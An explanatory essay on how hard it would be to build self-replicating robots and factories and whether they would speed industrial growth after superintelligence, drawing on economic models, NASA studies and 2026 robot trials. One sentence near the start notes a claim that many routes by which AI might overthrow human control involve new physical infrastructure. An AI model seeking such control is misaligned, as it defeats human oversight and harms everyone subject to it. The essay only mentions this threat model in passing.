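# How hard it is to build fast-replicating robots, and whether they would speed up industrial growth after superintelligence

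## The question, its terms and the present pace of growth

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast physical production could grow if machines took over human thinking. Much of what people expect from advanced AI, such as reasoning, writing and scientific discovery, happens inside computers. But producing electricity, chips, houses and weapons requires power plants and factories, which take labour, materials and time to build. One proposed way to avoid this delay is to build robots that can do all the work of making more robots and factories. It is unclear how hard such robots would be to make, how quickly they could multiply, and how much they would add to growth.

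A computer can copy a program in seconds, but most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Copies of an AI also need chips to run on, so the number of AIs cannot outgrow the factories for long. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that training a leading AI system takes about three months, bringing a new chip design into existing factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. AI could shorten all of these delays, but using it to produce more energy, chips or goods would still depend on how fast the world can add physical capital (machines, buildings, power plants and roads).

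The answer matters for more than living standards. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that if industry grew fast enough, a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. If output doubled every year, for example, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. Davidson and Hadshar add that many of the ways AI might overthrow human control involve new physical infrastructure.

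### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a computer. Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Both definitions cover only thinking, so an AI could meet either one without having a robot that can lift a steel beam. Physical skill therefore needs separate treatment.

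An actuator is any machine part that moves or applies force under control, from a gripper to a crane. The word matters because "robot" suggests a humanoid machine, while excavators, conveyor systems and arms bolted to a floor would do much of the work. Industrial expansion means the growth of physical output after AI takes over cognitive work. Davidson, Hadshar and Binder call very fast industrial expansion an "industrial explosion".

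Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. For steady growth at a continuous rate *g*,

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*.

An economy growing at 5% a year therefore doubles in 0.693 / 0.05, or about 14 years, and quadruples in 28. Published growth figures usually compare one year with the last, which gives a slightly different number from a continuous rate. At 3%, this changes the doubling time by only a few months and is hardly worth correcting. The difference matters at very high rates. An economy that doubles in exactly one year has grown by 100% on the usual measure, but its continuous rate is about 69%.

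The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If a robot costs $100,000 and the learning rate is 20%, the cost falls to $80,000 after one doubling, $64,000 after two and about $51,000 after three. Learning depends on the number of units made, not directly on time, so faster growth in production brings the savings sooner. At this learning rate, halving the cost takes a little over 18 years if cumulative production doubles every six years, but just over three years if it doubles every year.

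### How fast things grow now

In its October forecasts, the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). World output doubles in about 22 years at 3.1% a year, while US output would take about 30 years at its forecast rate of 2.3%.

AI already contributes to these figures, mostly through spending on it. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called accelerating investment in AI infrastructure a key factor keeping global growth near 3%. Such a building boom is still very different from an economy whose machines multiply without human help. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks twelve indicators of a possible AI-driven break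 in growth and found no decisive evidence of one as of July 2026.

The number of robots is growing faster than the economy. Davidson and Hadshar wrote in May 2025 that the world's robots had most recently doubled in six years, a growth rate of about 12% a year. Newer counts suggest a similar pace, perhaps slightly slower. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics put the number of working industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% on the year before. Its president, Jane Heffner, said the number had more than doubled in seven years, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). At 9% growth, the next doubling would take about eight years.

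Neither baseline shows how fast growth could be. Factories buy industrial robots when the machines pay for themselves at present prices and with present software, so the six-year figure mostly reflects demand. The 22-year figure describes an economy that needs people to staff whatever it builds. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains slow growth mainly by this need for workers. He argues that extra factories are of little use today because nobody would be free to work in them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If that is right, the present growth rate is weak evidence of how fast the machinery itself could expand production.

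### Who raised the question

The economist Robin Hanson took an early economic approach to the question, announcing a first version of his model on 30 September 1998 in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), found that world output might double every 18 months once machines could replace human workers. In June 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman framed the question in more physical terms on the Dwarkesh Podcast, asking how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce a second set of the same size. He thought it would take less than a year, falling to months. A rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar in 2025 divided the process into stages and tentatively put the first robot doublings at around a year. In 2026, Binder used the US government's input-output tables, which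 show how much of every industry's product each industry uses, to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

These estimates are close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting one of their two methods, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his work. The estimates also measure different things. Hanson's covers total world product, Davidson and Hadshar's counts robots and other actuators, and Binder's tracks physical output, which he does not convert into GDP because he thinks prices would shift too much for the conversion to mean anything. So "doubling in a year" means at least three different things, none of them directly comparable with the IMF's 3.1%.

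Hanson's model also shows how easily the robots themselves can drop out of sight. In his simplest version the steady growth rate of output is

*g* = (*a* + *αh* + *γd*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*),

where *a* is the growth of general technology (1% a year), *h* the growth of the human population (1.5%) and *d* the rate at which computers get cheaper. He assumed that their price halves every two years, so *d* is about 35%. The Greek letters measure how much output responds to human labour (*α*), to computers (*γ*) and to all other capital (*β*, set at 0.5). Before machine intelligence *α* is 0.25 and *γ* only 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3% and a doubling time of 16 years. Once machines can do any human job, labour's 0.25 passes from *α* to *γ*. Growth jumps to 45%.

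Nearly all of that jump comes from the falling price of computers, because a machine worker in this model costs what a computer costs. A machine that lays bricks also needs a body. Hanson mentions "a well-engineered android body" in his introduction, but the simple model doesn't price it separately. He also assumes that new capital is available as soon as someone pays for it and never wears out. The model is a good reason to take fast growth seriously, but it is weak evidence about robots and factories because it leaves out the things that make them slow.

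### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar describe industrial expansion as a sequence, which they offer as a simplification:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work while AI systems plan it, coach each worker and reorganise firms, which raises output without any new kind of machine.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other actuators replace human hands in every task, including the building of more robots and factories, so that the physical workforce can grow as fast as industry can make it.
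3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures, and multiply faster because small things take less time to make.

The boundaries would blur in practice, with robots taking over some jobs early and people keeping those where they had the clearest advantage. The order is based on the expectation that AI will master cognitive tasks before physical ones, because data on office work is plentiful, data on handling objects is expensive to collect, and virtual tasks avoid the practical difficulties of the physical world. Binder sees a smaller gap, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to run a robot. The main reason for delay would then be the supply of machines.

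The third stage is the most speculative. Shulman noted on the podcast that the chemistry behind non-biological nanotechnology is controversial, and he preferred to base his case on familiar kinds of robots. His caution seems right, because the argument over self-copying robots depends on the second stage, and we can assess it without knowing what very small machines might do.

### What a working robot would leave open

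This debate tends to conflate three questions. The first is whether engineers can build machines that do all the physical work of making more such machines, and demonstrations of robot skill provide evidence on this. The second is how fast those machines could multiply, together with the mines, factories and power stations that supply them. Estimating that speed requires production data and construction times. The third is whether industry would grow more slowly without the machines. Answering it requires comparing growth with and without them, and this comparison gets the least attention.

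The question of speed can mean how fast industry would grow from today's stock of equipment, or how fast it could grow with today's technology and a stock of equipment suited to growth. Binder drew this distinction in reply to a reader of his posts who objected that the production of advanced chips might limit growth. His one-year figure applies only to the second meaning. Moving from the present mix of industries to the suitable one would take several more years.

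If a company demonstrated machines that could build and run a factory producing the same machines, without human labour, it would prove that such machines can be built. It would not show that a lack of them had been limiting growth. If new power plants took four years to finish regardless of who built them, extra robots would stand idle until there was electricity to run them. Investors or governments might also decline to build the machines in large numbers. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, to the Effective Altruism Forum added a similar reservation, that Binder's analyses show very fast expansion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

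Economists differ over how much a few unautomated tasks would matter. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise growth, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. That favours the view that robots are essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a paper they label very preliminary, stress weak links, meaning tasks that stay slow or scarce and limit total output however cheap the others become. Robots would remove a weak link if it were human handwork, but it could equally be something they do not affect. In Hanson's model, unautomated jobs do less to slow growth. If jobs that only people can do keep a share of 0.05, compared with labour's earlier share of 0.25, output doubles in 27 months instead of 18. Much of the disagreement is about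 whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

The price of robots is a poor guide to how much they matter for growth. Binder finds that robots and chips would be a small part of an automated economy's output, and that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not change its growth rate much. But this calculation compares cheap robots with expensive ones, and in both cases the economy can manufacture its workers, which it could not do without robots, however cheap everything else became.

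How soon a lack of robots would slow growth depends on how much more people can produce without them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that people working under AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying three rough factors, and much of the increase would require new tools and buildings for the extra workers. If the guess is right, industrial output could double a little over three times before the lack of robots became the main obstacle, and robots would matter mostly for growth after that.

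## What a machine must make in order to copy itself

A robot that assembles another robot needs parts, electricity and instructions. It may get the parts from a warehouse, or it may have to make them from ore it mines and refines itself, which is far harder. People call both kinds of machine "self-replicating", so a claim about a self-replicating machine means little unless we know what people or other machines supply.

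### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying in the late 1940s, and his lectures on it appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He started from the puzzle that living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, while a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. Judging from machine tools alone, one might expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last.

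Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of finished parts. It has four components:

- a constructor (*A*), which can build any machine from a description of it;
- a copier (*B*), which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller (*C*), which switches the other two on and off in the right order;
- a stored description of *A*, *B* and *C*, on something like a punched tape.

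To copy the machine, the controller starts the copier, which turns the tape into two identical tapes. It then starts the constructor, which reads one tape, using it up, and builds a new *A*, *B* and *C*. The controller then attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and releases it. The parent now has no tape, so it cannot reproduce again. Von Neumann's editor, A. W. Burks, pointed out that making three tapes instead of two would leave both machines complete.

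The machine has to both follow the description on its tape and copy it. If it only followed the description, the new machine would have no tape and could not reproduce. Adding a description of the tape to the tape would not help, because that description would need a description of its own, and so on forever. The copier avoids this regress by duplicating the tape mark by mark, whatever the marks mean. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. Von Neumann had his machine copy a tape instead of inspecting its own body because a tape can be read from one end to the other, while a machine's parts connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already recorded.

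The scheme also works for a factory that makes other goods. If the tape describes an additional machine, *D*, each generation will build *D* as well as a copy of itself. Changing the description of *D* changes what all later generations produce, so engineers would need to make each improvement only once. But a random error in the description of the constructor will usually leave the next generation unable to reproduce.

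Von Neumann's argument shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but we can learn little from it about the practical difficulty, because he took finished parts for granted and set aside energy. He acknowledged that this had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, gives an extreme example of copying from nearly finished parts, in which a row of identical industrial robots are each complete except for one fuse. A working robot can "reproduce" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour, but almost all of the difficulty was in building the neighbour.

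### Closure

A self-copying system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it supplies for itself. The fuse-inserting robot has almost none, while a factory with full closure could start from rock and sunlight. Freitas and Gilbreath divide the requirement into matter, energy and information: the factory must turn raw materials into every part it contains, generate enough usable power, and direct all of the work. It must also make every part fast enough, because a factory that can make most of its parts in a year but needs ten years to make the bearings will take ten years to copy itself.

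AI would help most directly with information. The NASA team estimated that a lunar factory would need at most about 10<sup>12</sup> bits of instructions to copy itself. That is about 125 gigabytes, which was a very large computer memory in 1980 and now fits on a memory card. Writing instructions that cover every fault and breakdown is much harder than storing them. A superintelligence could presumably write them, but it would still need machines to make the parts.

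Parts cause trouble because each one may require a new machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose that a factory's initial design has *N* kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, *r* further kinds that are not yet on the list. If *r* stays the same at every step, the full list will have

*N* (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *N* / (1 − *r*)

kinds of part, provided that *r* is less than 1. At *r* = 0.5 the list doubles, and at *r* = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can never copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath were confident that the list does end for industry as a whole, since people and machines already make all the machines that industry uses. But they noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

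The factory also needs the right chemical elements. The NASA team calculated how much ordinary lunar soil a factory would need to process for each kilogram of useful output. For all three product mixes they tried, between 2 and 14 kg of soil was enough for more than 90% closure by mass. Getting to 100% took 45 kg for a simplified factory that used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry. Rare elements account for the difference, and designers can avoid some of them. The simplified factory, for instance, used aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt; lunar soil contains about 7% aluminium but only 14 parts per million of copper. The last few per cent should be easier to find on Earth, where geology has concentrated many metals into ores.

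### Why 96% is not nearly enough

Several studies from around 1980 estimated that a space factory could make 90–96% of what it needed by mass, according to Freitas and Gilbreath. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those studies looked at factories making other products, so they don't show that a factory could make 96% of itself. Even if it could, the supply of the other 4% would eventually limit its growth.

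Take an invented factory that weighs 100 tonnes, makes 96% of its own mass and can build a copy in a year. Each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, and suppliers can send 40 tonnes a year. One factory becomes two, then four, then eight, then sixteen by the end of the fourth year. In the fifth year, sixteen factories could build sixteen more, but this would take 64 tonnes of imports. They receive 40 tonnes, which is enough for ten copies. The general limit is

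copies per year = imports per year / [factory mass × (1 − closure)] = 40 / (100 × 0.04) = 10.

From then on the system adds ten factories a year, however many it already has. After ten years there are 76 factories, whereas uninterrupted doubling would have produced 1,024. Raising closure to 99% lifts the limit to 40 copies a year, but this allows only two more doublings before growth becomes linear again. If imports grew by 3% a year instead of staying fixed, the number of factories would eventually grow at about 3% a year too, roughly as fast as the world economy grows now.

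*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) models an industry on the Moon and finds the same problem. If the industry never made its own computer chips, the mass of chips it needed from Earth grew exponentially along with the rest of the industry. Although chips are tiny, launching them became unaffordable within a few decades.

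On Earth, the limit would take effect later, because a group of automated factories could buy chips from existing plants without paying for rockets. The group could keep doubling as long as its purchases were small compared with what those plants could sell. High closure therefore matters less at the start of an industrial expansion on Earth than it would on the Moon, but it becomes more important as the automated part of the economy outgrows its suppliers.

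### Factories on paper

The NASA team's design begins with a 100-tonne "seed" that unfolds on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots bring soil to a chemical plant, which separates the useful elements. Other machines cast and cut the parts, robots assemble them, and a roof of solar cells supplies power. The factory takes a year to set itself up and then makes 100 tonnes of its own components every working year.

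The one-year copying time in this design was a working assumption, though people often quote it as evidence that a factory could copy itself that fast. The team chose a seed mass of 100 tonnes, partly because it was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and adopted one year as a reasonable copying time. They then checked whether machines of about that mass could copy themselves in that time. Their estimates for the complete seed ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, including 15 to 76 tonnes for the chemical plant. The team called the design a proof of principle and the numbers crude. Their growth table also allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because solar power stops during the lunar night.

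The same table shows how much growth depends on the way the factories organise their work. If each factory builds its own copy and the copy does nothing until it is finished, one factory becomes 512 after ten working years, counting the year of setting up. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, *N* factories finish it in 1/*N* of a year and it can start helping immediately. After ten working years there are 12,367 factories. The machines are no more productive, but the doubling time falls from twelve months to about eight because less equipment sits unfinished. In practice, factories could not divide the work so neatly, so this is a best case.

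In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt of Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a faster system for deserts on Earth. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* recounts that they wanted to turn carbon dioxide into carbonate rock, and realised that the machinery would be prohibitively expensive unless it built itself. Their system would be a colony of small, specialised robots called auxons. Some would scrape up dirt, and others would carry it to electric ovens, which would extract iron, aluminium and silicon. Others would shape these materials into parts and assemble more auxons and solar panels.

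Lackner and Wendt expected the number of auxons to double every three to six months. Freitas and Merkle describe how the colony would separate the ten most common elements in desert soil at temperatures of up to 2,300 °C, using chemicals made from the same ten elements. But Lackner and Wendt did not list the elements in the robots, ovens, sensors or chip-making plant. They therefore did not show that the colony could make everything it needs to copy itself, and the short doubling time depends on this. The separation process also had other problems, including hydrogen leaks at 1,800 °C.

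*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists a mass of about 20 kg for an auxon and 100 tonnes for the NASA factory. This comparison understates the size of the auxon replicator, because no 20 kg machine in the proposal could copy itself. A digging auxon depends on the ovens, which depend on the solar array. The smallest thing that might reproduce is the colony, and its minimum size is unclear.

Metzger and colleagues would start by sending 7.7 tonnes of machines to the Moon, which need not be able to copy themselves. People on Earth would control these machines, which would make a cruder but larger second set from poor lunar metals. Later generations would be more sophisticated and need fewer imports. In the model, the lunar industry makes 90% of its electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. The process takes about 20 years. If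 the industry stays small until it no longer needs imports, it requires 12 tonnes of landed equipment and ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. If it grows as fast as possible, it requires 41 tonnes of landed equipment and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots.

Such different industries can grow from a few dozen tonnes because compound growth is so sensitive to its assumptions. If the solar cells get sunlight for 40% of each lunar day-night cycle instead of 70%, the industry's final size falls more than tenfold. Metzger and colleagues also assumed that the industry would make a rising share of its own electronics, and entered those percentages as targets. They expected robots to become dexterous enough to build lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on chips, as easily as people do. Their calculation leaves out the cost of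 developing the technology and paying the people who would operate it from Earth. It helps identify what would slow the industry down, but it doesn't show that the industry could do without imports.

### Machines that people have built

Real self-copying machines are much more modest. By 1959, researchers had built simple devices that could replicate in highly specialised surroundings. The NASA team proposed a series of harder tests. In Phase A, a robot arm would assemble a working copy of itself from supplied parts and load its own program into the copy. The copy would then have to build another, to show that it had inherited the ability. In Phase B, the robot would also make useful products. In Phase C, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it would have to make its own parts as well as the machines that make them. In Phase D, it would start from ores and soil.

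In 2005, Hod Lipson and his colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated robots made of motorised cubes that held together with electromagnets. A stack of cubes could bend over, pick up loose cubes and pile them into a second stack, and the new stack helped to complete itself. This was physical self-reproduction, but the researchers supplied each cube with its motor, electronics and program already inside, so it was an easier version of Phase A. In 2025 Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, reported bar-shaped modules that could join into larger robots, add further bars and replace damaged ones. The researchers again supplied the modules ready-made.

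Adrian Bowyer started RepRap, an open-source 3D printer project, at the University of Bath. His short note *John von Neumann and the Universal Constructor* (2006) credits von Neumann with inventing the self-copying manufacturing machine. A RepRap can print many of the plastic parts for another RepRap, but it cannot print the motors, circuit boards, bearings, metal rods or heated nozzle, and a person has to put everything together. Even a machine that could also assemble parts it couldn't make, as Cornell's robots did, would still need purchased motors and chips. Nobody has yet built a machine that can pass Phase D.

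### Why a bearing is harder than a frame

The parts that the machines can't make are much the same in all of these projects. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, the robots' structure is made on the Moon by the third generation, but their cameras, computers, motors and sensors still come from Earth. The NASA team's list of vitamin parts, meaning those that must be supplied from outside, was similar.

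A crudely made frame can still work. Metzger and colleagues assumed that the first machines made on the Moon would weigh two and a half times as much as the imported ones, because thicker metal can compensate for a weak alloy. But extra metal cannot fix a ball bearing that is slightly out of round, or a chip made from impure silicon. A motor needs good conductors, insulation, magnetic material and bearings, all fitted closely together. The tools that make such parts contain their own bearings and instruments, so each precision part tends to add many others to the list of things the factory must make.

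Chips are the hardest parts to make, because they need very pure materials and very clean buildings as well as precise tools. In the lunar model, the third generation has to produce 80 tonnes of construction equipment, about ten times the mass of the first set of machines, just so that the next generation can build dust-free laboratories. The NASA design set aside only 3 tonnes for making electronics, but a single advanced lithography machine today weighs more than 100 tonnes, as much as the entire NASA factory.

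A factory can manage with simpler chips, and Metzger and colleagues planned to begin with ones far less dense than those made on Earth. Such chips might be enough to control an excavator or a furnace, but probably not to run large numbers of superintelligent AIs. An economy that relied on those AIs would need to reproduce advanced chip plants or keep buying from them. Chips and bearings are so light that a factory could make 99% of its own mass and still be unable to produce a working copy, so a closure figure based on mass understates their importance.

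### Copying an industry

Putting all of this equipment into a small replicator is wasteful and sometimes impossible. A chip plant can supply millions of machines, but a 100-tonne factory would need only a few chips, so the plant would be idle most of the time. Some equipment also stops working well below a certain size. The NASA team's acid-based chemical plants weighed 1,250 kg each, and the smallest practical version was thought to weigh about 1,000 kg. If a complete chip plant weighed 10,000 tonnes, it could not fit inside a 100-tonne factory, but it would make up only 1% of an industry weighing a million tonnes.

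Metzger and colleagues rejected the term "self-replicator" for their lunar industry because one laboratory on the Moon could make the chips for every site, with transport connecting it to specialised producers elsewhere. They pointed out that businesses and industries on Earth don't copy themselves as complete units either. A steelworks grows by buying machines from firms that buy its steel, and it doesn't make its own computers.

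The Moon was a special case because launch costs made outside supplies so expensive. Freitas and Gilbreath thought the main advantage of a fully automatic replicating factory was that it could work where there were no people. On Earth, such a factory could draw on ores, roads, power lines and existing industry. The difficulty of fitting a whole economy into 100 tonnes is therefore weak evidence against fast industrial expansion on Earth. The short copying times on paper are equally weak evidence for fast expansion, because nobody has designed the machines in full.

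For this expansion to happen, the supply chain as a whole must achieve closure, but no single robot needs to be able to copy itself. A welding robot can do nothing but weld if other machines mine the ore, make the chips, build the power stations and assemble more welding robots. The world economy already achieves closure, though probably no single country does, since even the largest import some of their machinery and materials. Freitas and Gilbreath described an industrialised nation as a self-replicating system made of people and machines.

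Today that system depends on people to drive the trucks, repair the furnaces, wire the buildings and fix whatever the automatic equipment gets wrong. If machines could do most of these jobs but not all of them, the need for workers in the remaining jobs would limit growth in the same way as the 4 tonnes of imports in the example. Industry could keep doubling as long as enough people could move into those jobs. After that, it could grow only as fast as the workforce or the output of each worker.

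## Whether machines could do all the physical work

Binder expects robots to proliferate once AI can do the cognitive work that people do, and in July 2026 he explained why he thinks they could also take over the physical jobs that industry still needs people for. His case has two premises:

1. An AI that can do all remote work can also learn to operate machines.
2. Suitable bodies already exist, or engineers could build them without new science.

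If both are true, machines could do nearly all the physical work of production, though Binder allows that there might be a few tasks they couldn't do at first. This argument covers only whether anyone would know what to build, and he treats the number of robots that factories could make as a separate problem.

### From remote work to operating machines

People already drive vehicles and perform surgery remotely. If remote work includes jobs like these, an AGI can operate machines by definition. Binder accepts that a narrower definition could cover programming and paperwork but not operating machines. He doubts that AI will develop that way, because the rest of remote work demands much the same skills, including learning on the job. A person with those skills can handle unfamiliar controls passably within hours and skillfully within months.

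The definition leaves open when such an AI would arrive. If controlling a body is the last skill that AI learns, AI could outperform people at science and management for years while still needing them for physical work. Whether that happens depends on how easily skill at desk work carries over to physical control.

Some evidence comes from a challenge that the roboticist Benjie Holson set in September 2025. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* listed 15 everyday tasks for robots, such as opening a door, using a key and peeling an orange. A robot had to work autonomously, in a single uncut video, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He chose tasks that he thought would require better fingers, touch or force sensing, and expected it to be at least a year before robots could do the hardest. Within months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15,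 according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

The robot could win a medal with one good video, but its average success rate was 52%, according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company started with π0.6, a model it had already trained on large amounts of robot data, and trained it further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. It also gave further training to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for π0.6.

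This is evidence against the idea that an AI could learn physical skills just by reading about them. People rarely write down how hard to press when they scrub a pan, and most couldn't explain it if they tried. But the standard model was far from AGI, so its failure is weak evidence about how long an AGI would take to learn these skills.

There are also reasons to expect robots to learn quickly. The models with the best judgement react too slowly to correct a slipping grip, but companies already pair them with smaller, faster controllers. Binder adds that a grasp lasts only a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms, or a simulator, could practise it an enormous number of times. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot company Figure, describes training one layer of a robot's controller entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. Simulators still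 reproduce real physics too poorly for many handling tasks, but improving them mostly takes programming and physics, and AI could help with both long before it could do every remote job.

### Robots at work in 2026

Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 broke sprinting records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. In OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, suggested that a better test is whether humanoids can work autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and produce something of economic value.

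Unfamiliar places are still difficult for robots. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. In September 2026, Figure published results from 30 homes in which its robots had never trained. The robots completed 56% of trials of chores such as making beds and folding towels, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%, so broad training helps a great deal. Robots may also come to need less separate training for each task. Live in the Future reports that a newer Physical Intelligence model, π0.7, matched the company's specialist models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

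Robots do better in factories, where they can repeat one job. During a ten-month pilot in 2025, a Figure humanoid at BMW's South Carolina plant positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that the robot did the same operation throughout, in surroundings BMW had prepared for it, and that carmakers almost never publish how fast a person does the same job.

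Humanoid robots at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. In their first year, the robots ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. At that speed, a success rate of exactly 98% would mean a failure about every half hour. The 1,000 hours seem to be the combined total for about a dozen robots, because a dozen robots working 1,000 hours each could have loaded about a million parts. If so, each robot averaged only about 80 hours that year.

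A high success rate can also hide slow work. Aitu, which develops robots for garment factories, claims that they successfully separate pieces of fabric 97% of the time, for one type of fabric and one kind of product (Xinhua, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, its chief executive had said the robots were only 20–30% as efficient as a worker (潮新闻, *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成*, 2026). The robots also needed different hands for different steps.

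The most impressive reliability figure comes from a trial in an electronics factory, where a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, its maker told Xinhua. If errors occur at random, a robot with an error rate above about 0.13% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect run that long. Binder thinks 99.9% reliability is good enough for factory work if an AI can recognise and fix the remaining failures, so the G2 may be close. But this was one day's work on one kind of job, and the company chose to publicise it.

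Some robots do useful work with occasional human help. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that a robot controlled by its software packed real customer orders for a full warehouse shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy at a laundromat in San Francisco.

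Outside the companies' own sites, results are much worse. PhAIL, a public leaderboard, tests how well AI models move items from one box to another. *Introducing PhAIL* describes hundreds of runs per model on the same robot arm, with an operator who doesn't know which model is in control. In April 2026, the best of four openly available models worked at 5% of human speed, and the robot needed help about every four minutes. Another model's score fell by 22 percentage points when something blocked its camera. Part of the gap is to be expected, since companies may have better private models and can adjust a robot to one workplace. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a robot with a 97% success rate in one factory would do nearly as well in the next.

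These robots have taken over separate steps in production, but people still do the work in between. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual processes well but cannot yet handle production from start to finish without people.

### The jobs an expanding economy needs

Whether suitable robot bodies exist depends on which jobs they have to do. Binder used the US input-output tables to calculate which industries an economy would need if it put its output into growing further, with robots and chips in place of workers. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the result. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear, so such an economy could grow without robot waiters, nurses or teachers.

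He then looked up the occupations in those industries in O\*NET, a US database that breaks jobs into tasks. He weighted each task by the number of people who do it and sorted the tasks by what a machine would need to take them over.

| Kind of work | Share | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, data collection, coordination, and tasks that would become unnecessary | just over half | software |
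| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | added sensors and an AI at the controls |
| Inspecting, measuring and reading instruments | 8% | fixed sensors, drones or walking robots |
| Manual work | 33% | robots |

About half of the manual work takes place in factories. Another 32% is field work, such as construction, and the remaining 18% is maintenance and repair, which often includes installing new equipment. Maintenance and repair therefore account for about 6% of all the work.

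This breakdown suggests that much less of the work requires a humanlike body than people might expect. But it counts tasks, not the time they take. If an electrician's job has ten listed tasks and five are manual, the job counts as half manual even if those five fill most of the day. The list also comes from an economy that employs people, so it hardly covers robot repair, and an economy run by robots would have vast numbers of them to repair.

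The larger problem is that the categories describe what kind of machine a task would need, without showing that anyone can build it. Binder acknowledges this for construction, saying that a rigorous study would grade each task from already demonstrated to truly hard and look for other building methods for the hard ones. He has not done this. We can therefore use the 33% figure to decide where to look for difficulties, but not to conclude that two-thirds of the problem is solved.

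### Bodies, and what remote control can show

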